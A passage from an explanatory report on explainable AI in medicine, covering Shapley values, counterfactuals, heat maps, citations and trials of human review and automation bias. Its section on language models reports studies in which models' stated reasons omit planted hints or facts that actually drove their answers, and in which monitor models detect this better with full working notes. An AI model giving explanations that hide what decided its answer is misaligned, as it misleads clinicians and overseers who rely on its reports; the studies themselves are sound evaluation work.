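*φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *p* is the number of inputs, *S* is a group of inputs that doesn't include *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given only the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is a weight, the second is the change in the output from adding *j* to *S*, and the sum runs over every possible group *S*. In effect, the program adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the changes in output from adding *j*.

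The man's two signs can arrive in only two orders:

| Order | Change when fever arrives | Change when low blood pressure arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Blood pressure first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

Fever therefore contributes 20 percentage points and low blood pressure 30. Together they make up the whole rise from 10% to 60%.

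The contributions always add up in this way, and an input that never changes the output always gets zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists these two properties and two others, and notes that no other attribution method has all four. In practice, the starting point is usually the average output for some reference group, not the score of a patient with no signs. If the average patient's risk were 14%, the man's contributions would add up to 46 points. A doctor who doesn't know the reference group can't tell what the numbers measure.

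A model with 46 inputs has about 70 trillion possible groups of inputs, so for most complex models the software estimates the average from a sample of these groups.

Even exact Shapley values are easy to misread. Without a fever, the man's score would be 30%, not the 40% that "Fever: 20 points" suggests. The two signs together add 20 points beyond what they add separately, and the method assigns half of that to each.

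Correlated inputs cause more trouble. Suppose the software also receives a second blood pressure reading that always matches the first. If the program accounts for this, whichever reading it considers second adds nothing, so the two share the credit. The formula now gives fever about 23 points and each reading about 13, which puts fever at the top of the list even though low blood pressure is still the more important sign. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes this dilution and warns that a less important input can rank above a more important one simply because no other input resembles it.

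The program also has to fill in the inputs it leaves out, using values from patients who resemble this one or from patients in general. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains that these two methods give different results when inputs are correlated, and that using patients in general can create impossible people, such as a child under 16 with a driver's licence. In hospital data, the result might be a pregnant 80-year-old. The model's training data included no such patient, but its output for her still affects the explanation.

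Shapley values also don't show what causes disease. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a measured value is high either because a person is ill or because they ate a carbohydrate-rich breakfast. Among people with a high reading, those who ate such a breakfast are less likely to be ill, because the breakfast accounts for the reading. The breakfast therefore gets a negative Shapley value, and a careless reader would conclude that it protects against the disease. To avoid this mistake, the reader has to know how the measurement works, which Shapley values don't show.

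Finally, the contributions add up to the model's prediction even when that prediction is wrong. If the man's real risk is 15%, the doctor will still see 20 points for fever and 30 for blood pressure.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. For the same man, it might read: "With normal blood pressure, your score would have been 20% instead of 60%." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this format during the debate over the GDPR to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

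To find a counterfactual, a program starts from the patient's own data, *x*, and looks for the most similar data, *x*′, that would change the result:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≤ *t*.

Here *f* is the model, *t* is the score at which the decision changes, and *d* measures how different the two sets of data are. If the hospital sends everyone with a score above 40% to intensive care, the man would have stayed on the ward if he had had no fever (a score of 30%) or normal blood pressure (20%). If the limit is 25%, only normal blood pressure would have kept him there. Somebody has to choose *d*, which means deciding whether losing a fever is a bigger or smaller change than regaining normal blood pressure.

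Counterfactuals have the advantage that an auditor can test them by changing the blood pressure in the record, running the model again, and seeing whether the score falls to 20%. This works for any black box. A counterfactual that passes this test is a true account of how the model behaves, but it covers only one change and reveals little about the rest of the calculation.

The explanation is easy to mistake for medical advice. If a doctor gives the man a drug that raises his blood pressure, his score will fall to 20%, but his risk may not, because he still has the infection that lowered his blood pressure. The model learned from people whose blood pressure was normal without the drug.

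Correlated inputs can also make counterfactuals less reliable. In a model with more inputs, a program might change the blood pressure to normal but leave the racing pulse and abnormal blood tests that usually go with low blood pressure. Few real patients have this combination, so the new score may be unreliable. And if the model is wrong about the man, the counterfactual may still describe the model accurately, but the model it describes is faulty.

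### Heat maps over images

Attribution to single inputs makes little sense for an X-ray, because one grey pixel means nothing by itself. Image software usually displays a heat map instead, with warm colours over the regions that supposedly mattered most. Radiologists most often see maps from a method called Grad-CAM, which works in four steps:

1. The network analyses the image. One of its last layers produces many small grids, *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on, each with high values wherever the network has detected a particular pattern.
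2. For each grid, the program calculates how much the score for "tumour", *y*, would rise if the values in the grid rose slightly. The average over all the grid's cells is that grid's weight, *α*ₖ.
3. The program multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces negative totals with zero: map = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*F*ₖ).
4. It stretches the result over the original image and colours it in.

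Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and their values in one cell are 4 and 5. That cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. The final map is blurry because the grids are small. In one common network, each cell covers a 32-by-32-pixel square.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, the map highlights a kidney. The radiologist sees a kidney, but the network may have responded to something else in the same place.

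Radiologists tend to judge a map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at. This tests how plausible the map is, which can be misleading. For example, some models that detect a collapsed lung have learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would look wrong because it would highlight the drain, but it would alert radiologists to a problem that a plausible map highlighting the lung would hide. The review for radiologists adds that methods often disagree, and that a doctor who picks the map that fits their own opinion is no longer checking the software.

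### Do heat maps show what drove the output?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps by replacing the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output end and working backwards. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a faithful heat map should have changed completely. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, however much of the network the researchers randomized.

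They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real relationship between image and label to learn. Guided Backpropagation still produced maps that looked sensible. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without identifying what an image shows.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that a sanity check's result depends partly on the task. When images contained two objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. The paper doesn't dispute that a map should depend on the model, but its finding means that passing or failing a single test isn't enough to approve or reject a method.

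At first, medical researchers mostly tested whether the maps found the disease. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that in 2022 a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar compared seven heat map methods with radiologists on ten common conditions in chest X-rays, and all seven did worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, published in 2025, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The newer network in that study produced better maps. But when a map misses the lesion, these tests can't show whether it is a bad explanation of a good model or an accurate explanation of a bad one.

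Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. The researcher removes the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts with an empty image and puts the highest-ranked parts back first. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied both tests to seven explanation methods, using a model that classifies breast MRI scans.

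The result depended heavily on how the patches were removed. Painting them black gave an area under the confidence curve of 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for patches removed in random order. Lower is better, so the map seemed barely better than random. Making the model skip the patches instead gave 0.336 and 0.512, which showed that the map was clearly informative. The proposed explanation is that black patches made the images so unlike the training data that the model's confidence collapsed whichever patches were removed. The model was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate models, but the problem with black patches probably isn't limited to weak ones.

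A study of brain tumours shows why a better-looking heat map isn't necessarily more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. They trained one network normally and another with an extra objective that rewarded it for keeping its heat map consistent when they flipped or cropped the image.

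| Measure | Normal training | Extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest point lies inside the tumour | 27% | 36% |
| Share of the heat inside the tumour | 11% | 18% |
| Insertion test (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but their scores improved on one test of faithfulness, got worse on another, and stayed the same on a third, which is not in the table. Earlier work on these images found that a program can predict a tumour's type from parts of the image outside the tumour. If this network did the same, a map centred on the tumour would be misleading.

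The worst results come from newer systems that answer written questions about an image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, divided chest X-rays into 256 squares, hid one square at a time, and recorded how much the answer shifted. They compared these shifts with heat maps of the model's "attention", the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the next step. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17, so the highlighted squares mattered slightly less than the others. On a second set of X-rays, it was about +0.06. The maps were therefore almost no help in identifying which squares affected the answer in either set.

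Another system, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received the question without the X-ray. Any heat map for it would be misleading, because it would suggest that the system used the X-ray. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the tests of whether the maps highlight the disease, so the tests can be passed. However, one of them scored only 0.690 on an insertion test, compared with 0.666 for a random order.

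Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that existing methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous validation instead and warned against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Five years later, these findings suggest they are still largely right about images. Some methods are better than chance, but a radiologist looking at one patient's map cannot tell whether that map is a good one.

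Cinà and colleagues object that hospital records are different. A blood sugar value has a clear meaning, so if an explanation lists it as the main reason, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. They also say that hospitals can both explain a model and test it. These are good arguments for showing attributions to developers, who can discard an implausible model before it reaches a trial. But the doctor can only judge whether the explanation is plausible, not whether the model used the blood sugar value.

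### Language models that state their reasons

A language model will give reasons for its answer in prose that a doctor can read without training in statistics. But the model generates these reasons in the same way as the rest of its output, and they aren't a record of the calculation that produced the answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can affect the answer because the model processes it when generating the answer. Researchers have therefore tested whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the answer.

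Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to answer in up to five steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one step's evidence at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six other models on 150 questions. Removing a clinical fact or concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time (21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong). Pairs of models agreed on the answer in 81% of cases but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited, so a second model's agreement on the answer is weak evidence that the first model's reasons were good.

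These low percentages don't prove that the stated reasons were false. Suppose the emergency department sends every patient with a score above 25% to intensive care. Removing the man's fever lowers his score from 60% to 30%, so the decision stays the same. The test would count fever as irrelevant, although it contributed 20 points. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a good doctor would also keep the same answer after losing one of them. This may be part of why correct answers changed less often.

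Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, avoided part of this problem by examining the reasoning as well as the answer. They collected about 364,000 outputs from 14 models. In one test, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, still discussed the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the written reasoning nor the answer.

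Two clinicians examined 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the same answer was therefore usually acceptable, and some of the edited facts may not have needed a mention. Reasoning about a disease that the question no longer mentions is harder to excuse. Most of these models were small and already old by 2026, so the exact percentage is a poor guide to the best current ones.

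Researchers can also measure which facts affect a model's answer and compare them with the facts in its explanation. In one medical question from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, about three times that of the next most influential fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. A doctor reading them would have had no reason to check whether the mental status was recorded correctly.

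Planted hints provide the clearest evidence, because researchers know what changed the answer. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half the cases but followed it just as readily.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated this on 8,627 questions with three models, including the more recent GPT-5.4. They added either a made-up clinical fact that supported a wrong answer or a bare statement that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the made-up fact and 49% of the time after the bare statement. The statement raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing that answer by 71 percentage points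 when it seemed to come from an authority, but by only 4 when it seemed to come from the patient. In a hospital, an old misdiagnosis could have similar authority if staff have copied it from note to note until it looks like established history.

On a subset of 1,153 questions, the models' working notes mentioned the misleading line in 81% to 98% of cases, but the answers shown to users mentioned it in only 7% to 90%, depending on the model and the type of line. GPT-5.4's visible answers left out the bare statement 87% of the time. A second model that checked for this influence caught 78% of the corrupted answers when given an open model's full notes, and at most 32% when given only the answer. Companies with the most advanced models withhold the full notes, so a hospital usually has only the less informative text.

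Even full notes can omit something that influenced them. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 sets of notes that never mentioned the misleading line, cut them off at various points, attached them to a version of the question without that line, and let the model finish. The model still tended towards the wrong answer, which means the line had influenced the notes without appearing in them. Notes may also become less useful, because recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

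### Citing the source

Software can avoid some of these problems by linking each claim to the passage it is based on. Suppose the heart clinic's software produces the sentence "Symptoms have worsened since last month" with a link to a line in the family doctor's letter. The cardiologist can read that line and check within seconds whether the letter supports the claim, without knowing how the model works. If the software must quote the passage word for word, a simple text search can confirm that the quotation appears in the letter.

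Unlike a Shapley value or a counterfactual, a citation shows whether a claim matches the record, not whether the claim affected the ranking. In the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, every step had to include an exact quotation, yet hiding the quoted evidence changed few of the answers. A language model could therefore cite five true facts about the woman but rank her low because of a sixth that it never mentioned.

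For many clinical purposes, knowing whether a claim is correct matters more than knowing what led the model to make it. If a summary lists a penicillin allergy, the doctor needs to know whether the patient has it, not which of the network's weights produced the statement. Citations are much better than the model's stated reasoning for checking such claims.

Links don't help much with omissions, because there is nothing to click on when the software leaves out a symptom. The linked passage may also be wrong, as with the copied misdiagnosis, or it may be real but fail to support the claim. For example, "no chest pain at rest" doesn't justify writing "no chest pain", but a reader will only notice the difference by opening the link.

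### Which method meets which legal demand?

No method satisfies every rule, partly because the rules require explanations for different readers. A patient who wants to contest a decision and a radiologist who has to use a device safely need different information.

| Legal demand | Method that fits best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice: explain to the person what was "actually applied" in an automated decision | An interpretable model, or counterfactuals that the hospital has checked by rerunning the model | Counterfactuals don't describe the whole procedure |
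| EU AI Act, Article 13: let the hospital interpret an output and use it properly | Test results and a statement of what each score means in practice | Why this patient got this score |
| FDA, fourth criterion: let a professional review the basis for a recommendation | Citations of the patient's record and of guidelines, with a list of missing data | Whether the cited facts drove the recommendation |
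| French law: make sure users can understand how the algorithm works | An interpretable model, or a good general description | The reasons for one result |

Shapley values could help answer the European court and the FDA, since they identify the facts that seem to have mattered most. But a list of contributions is hard for most patients to understand, and a hospital that uses one should be able to say how it handled correlated inputs. Heat maps don't clearly meet any of these demands. They may help a radiologist find a suspicious area more quickly, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't justify treating them as an account of what a system actually applied.

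A language model's stated reasons are the riskiest choice for a hospital that has to explain an automated decision. They are concise and easy to understand, as the court requires, but the planted hints show that they can leave out what decided the result. The hospital could produce a counterfactual instead. For the woman ranked 187th, it would delete the missed appointments from her record, run the ranking again and report her new place. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the hospital would need to run the ranking perhaps 20 times with each version of the record and compare her average places.

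## Do explanations and human review make care safer?

A faithful explanation helps a patient only if reading it leads a clinician to a better decision, and human review helps only if the reviewer prevents more harm than they cause. Researchers have tested both, mostly on written cases, and the results are worse than lawmakers seem to have expected.

### A trial with deliberately biased software

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. They saw a model's estimates for six others and a colleague's opinion for the last.

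Three of the six estimates came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map over the chest X-ray with each estimate. The other 231 saw the estimates without heat maps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

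| Model | Estimate only | Estimate and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps made little difference in either row, although they showed clear signs of the model's bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the model. About two-thirds of the participants didn't know that a model could be biased in this way, so many may not have been looking for such signs.

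The trial doesn't prove that heat maps are useless against bias. With the biased model, the two groups differed by about 2 points, and the data were compatible with anything from a harm of about 3 points to a benefit of about 7. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, with no patient present and no consequences for their decisions. Half of the AI estimates came from a biased model, far more than a hospital would knowingly tolerate.

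### When explanations help

Other studies mostly find that explanations add little to the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated eight studies at low risk of bias, about one in six of those it covered. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs and were right 82.5% of the time without AI. Their accuracy rose to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but that last increase could easily be due to chance. In another of the eight, 118 people preferred counterfactual explanations to two other kinds and trusted them more, but they weren't medical experts, and users' satisfaction with an explanation doesn't make care safer.

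Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect, and their study shows why explanations are hard to judge. They asked 220 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Some of the advice came with a marked region on the patient's X-ray, and some with a more general explanation based on similar images from other patients. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked region were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the general explanation. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with the marked region and 26.1% with the general explanation.

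If the software is right in 90% of cases, the marked region is still the better choice. It raises physicians' accuracy by 7.5 points in those cases and lowers it by 2.5 in the rest, an average gain of about 6.5 points. But it seems to work by making physicians more willing to agree with the software, and with either explanation they got about three-quarters of the cases wrong when the software was wrong.

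An experiment that tests only correct advice can't show whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct. In that design, anything that persuades clinicians to agree with the software will improve their scores, even if it has no bearing on the diagnosis.

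Written reasoning may help doctors more than pictures do. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Spitzer and colleagues, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who had no model. The gain was smaller for those who saw the model's ordinary answer or a list of possible diagnoses. A radiologist can compare a written step with the scan, which might help even if the step isn't what led the model to its answer. But persuasive reasoning for a wrong diagnosis could do more harm than the wrong diagnosis alone.

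Evans (2026) describes evaluations of explanations with healthcare professionals as inconclusive about clinical usefulness and trust. That fits these results, since the effect of explanations depends so much on how often the advice was right. It would be reasonable to show clinicians an explanation that improves their accuracy in a realistic test, but unwise to rely on it to reveal the software's mistakes.

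### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias affects experienced specialists too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

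Language models have the same effect even on doctors who have been taught about the models' weaknesses. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with help from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output. One group received correct advice on all six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. If the whole 11.6-point difference came from the three cases with errors, the second group scored about 23 points lower on those cases, on average.

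Doctors already reject a lot of good advice from AI, so making them more sceptical may not make care safer. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists the predictions of a chest X-ray system that was more accurate than most of them. The predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy. The radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, when both were often based on the same features of the image. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a hospital would usually do better to give a case either to the software or to a radiologist than to have the radiologist use the software.

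So a login-screen warning that "AI can make mistakes" could backfire. Doctors need to be more sceptical when the software is wrong and less sceptical when it is right, but they often can't tell which it is.

### Is a doctor with AI better than AI alone?

In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 with their usual reference sources or those sources alone. The median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

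A 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues got better results by having 70 clinicians and a language model assess cases independently, after which the model summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the model gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% when they used ordinary references instead. The model alone scored 90%, though the difference between it and the clinicians who used it could have been due to chance. The trial supports structured collaboration over just giving a doctor a chatbot, but it provides no evidence that the doctors improved on the model.

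Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The team tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

That pattern is a problem for laws that permanently require a human decision, because the AI keeps improving. A cardiologist who improved the results of a mediocre ranking program in 2022 might worsen those of its 2027 replacement. But the average hides exceptions, and the people in most of these experiments had never worked with the system. In a hospital, a doctor might also know something the AI doesn't, such as what the family doctor said on the phone. Experiments with written cases usually give the doctor and the AI the same facts, so they don't test one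 of the best reasons for involving a doctor.

### Mammography with fewer human readers

Breast screening offers better evidence because researchers have tested AI on women attending ordinary appointments. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to one where software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and any suspicious areas the software had marked.

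| Result | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Healthy women called back unnecessarily | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The last row, which the team published in January 2026, is the most important. Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily good, since some would never have harmed the woman. A cancer that appears between screenings was either missed by the programme or grew quickly. The trial was designed to show that the rate of these cancers was not meaningfully higher with AI, and it did show this. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

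MASAI shows that a screening programme can cut human readings of mammograms by 44% without apparent harm to the women. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that a programme can remove human readings entirely. It also tested only one software system in one region of Sweden.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, addressed that question more directly. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system independently read mammograms from 55,581 women, then compared how many cancers different combinations would have found. Two radiologists found 250, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and the AI alone found 246. The radiologist and AI together found more than the AI alone, probably because either reader could flag a mammogram for further discussion, so the radiologist could add a suspicion but could not cancel the AI's.

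### What Microsoft's simulated patients can show

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of the MAI-DxO system in *Science*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the system as a step towards medical superintelligence. Most earlier tests gave the AI all the facts at once. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO has to decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to stop, revising its possible diagnoses as it goes.

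EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians reached it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the same project, describes how the simulation works. A language model called the "Gatekeeper" holds the full case file and reveals a fact only when the diagnostician asks for it. If the diagnostician orders a test that the original report never mentioned, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered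 a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser and made the correct diagnosis for $795.

This is a fair way to test whether a system asks good questions and interprets the answers well. Every participant faces the same patient, researchers know the right answer, and nobody gets hurt. The AI's lead is also too large to dismiss as a quirk of the format. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a similar result from another study, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians.

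But the Gatekeeper doesn't simulate patients who forget symptoms, lie about their drinking or leave before a blood test. The hard cases also include no healthy people, so they can't show how often the AI would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The physicians were generalists working alone, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The simulation also doesn't measure whether the diagnoses would help patients live longer. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which researchers will compare the AI's assessments of real patients with those of physicians.

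The *Science* comparison also tested the AI against physicians, so it doesn't show what happens when a physician reviews the AI's diagnoses. The scores do suggest that this would be difficult. In 100 of the hard cases, the AI would get 17 wrong. A physician who replaced its diagnosis with their own whenever they disagreed would turn many of the 83 right answers into wrong ones. To do better, the physician has to recognise which 17 are wrong. This may be easier than solving the cases from scratch, just as people can check a crossword answer they would never have found, but somebody needs to test it.

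### Losing skill

Reviewers also have to keep their skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before they started using AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

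A fall of 6 points within months is alarming, but the study wasn't randomised. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed. If the doctors did lose skill, that undermines a common argument for human review, that the doctor can take over when the software fails. It would then make sense for hospitals to have doctors do some examinations without AI and to measure their results, though the patients in those examinations might have had better ones with AI.

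### When review adds errors

Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the software is wrong, how often reviewers correct its errors, and how often they change correct outputs to wrong ones. Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the errors (20 cases) but also change 5% of the 950 correct outputs to wrong ones (about 48 cases). The total rises from 50 errors to about 78, so on this count the patients would have been better off without review.

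In general, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*), or *w* < *ce* / (1 − *e*).

Here the limit is 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 2.1%. Reviewers who wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs would do some good, bringing the total down to about 40 errors. The limit becomes much stricter as the software improves:

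| Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected, at 40% | Highest rate of wrong changes before review adds errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

The same reviewers, with the same 1% rate of wrong changes, would therefore help when the software makes 50 errors but do harm when it makes 10. This is one possible explanation for the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

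Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that at the heart clinic, each of the software's 50 errors puts an urgent patient too low on the list, while each wrong change by the cardiologist gives an early appointment to a patient who could have waited. If the first kind of error does five times as much harm, the 20 corrections prevent 100 units of harm and the 48 wrong changes cause 48. Review is then clearly worthwhile, even though it increases the number of errors. The harm prevented would equal the harm caused if each of the software's errors did about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong change.

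Review can also look worse when errors are weighted by severity. Reviewers may mostly catch obvious mistakes, like an appointment for a patient who has died, and miss a subtle one that delays treatment. If 2 of the 20 corrected errors were serious (10 units of harm each) and 18 were minor (1 unit each), review would prevent 38 units of harm. If 3 of the 48 wrong changes were serious and the other 45 minor, review would cause 75 units.

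If the clinic has spare early appointments, it could let the cardiologist move patients up the list without approval but require a colleague's agreement to move anyone down. This could prevent some of the most harmful mistaken changes.

### Does a rule requiring oversight make bad systems acceptable?

In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which legitimises the use of flawed systems without fixing them. The overseer then takes the blame for failures that began with the decision to use the system.

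The same problem can arise in medicine. Suppose the heart clinic's supplier has a ranking program that makes too many mistakes to run unattended. The hospital has a cardiologist approve each list, which satisfies its lawyers, and nobody asks the supplier to improve the program. If the cardiologist catches 40% of the program's errors, the other 60% still affect patients, as do any mistakes the cardiologist adds.

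Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the human. Under his proposal, a hospital would have to measure *c* and *w* before relying on review. If it couldn't show that its reviewers do more good than harm, it would have to improve the review, improve the software or stop using the software.

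The best reply to Green is that people can design better human review. His own proposal depends on this being possible at least sometimes. The evidence for the usual suggestions for improving it varies a lot.

Clinicians need time to oversee AI carefully, but time alone is probably not enough. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that rushed clinicians have little room for careful oversight, and that regulators and hospitals should give them clear and limited roles. Limited roles are more realistic than asking a nurse to watch for everything that could go wrong. But the physicians in Jabbour's trial were not rushing between patients, and the biased model still misled them.

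Training has the weakest support of the four common suggestions. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed planted mistakes. Practice at spotting their own software's typical errors, with feedback on the ones they missed, might help doctors more than general lessons about AI.

Having doctors commit to an answer before seeing the software's reduces automation bias. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, the radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so the method may prevent some errors but cause others. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between clinicians who gave their opinion first and those who saw the AI's first. Users may also dislike such methods. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's advice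 on food. People relied less on wrong advice but gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

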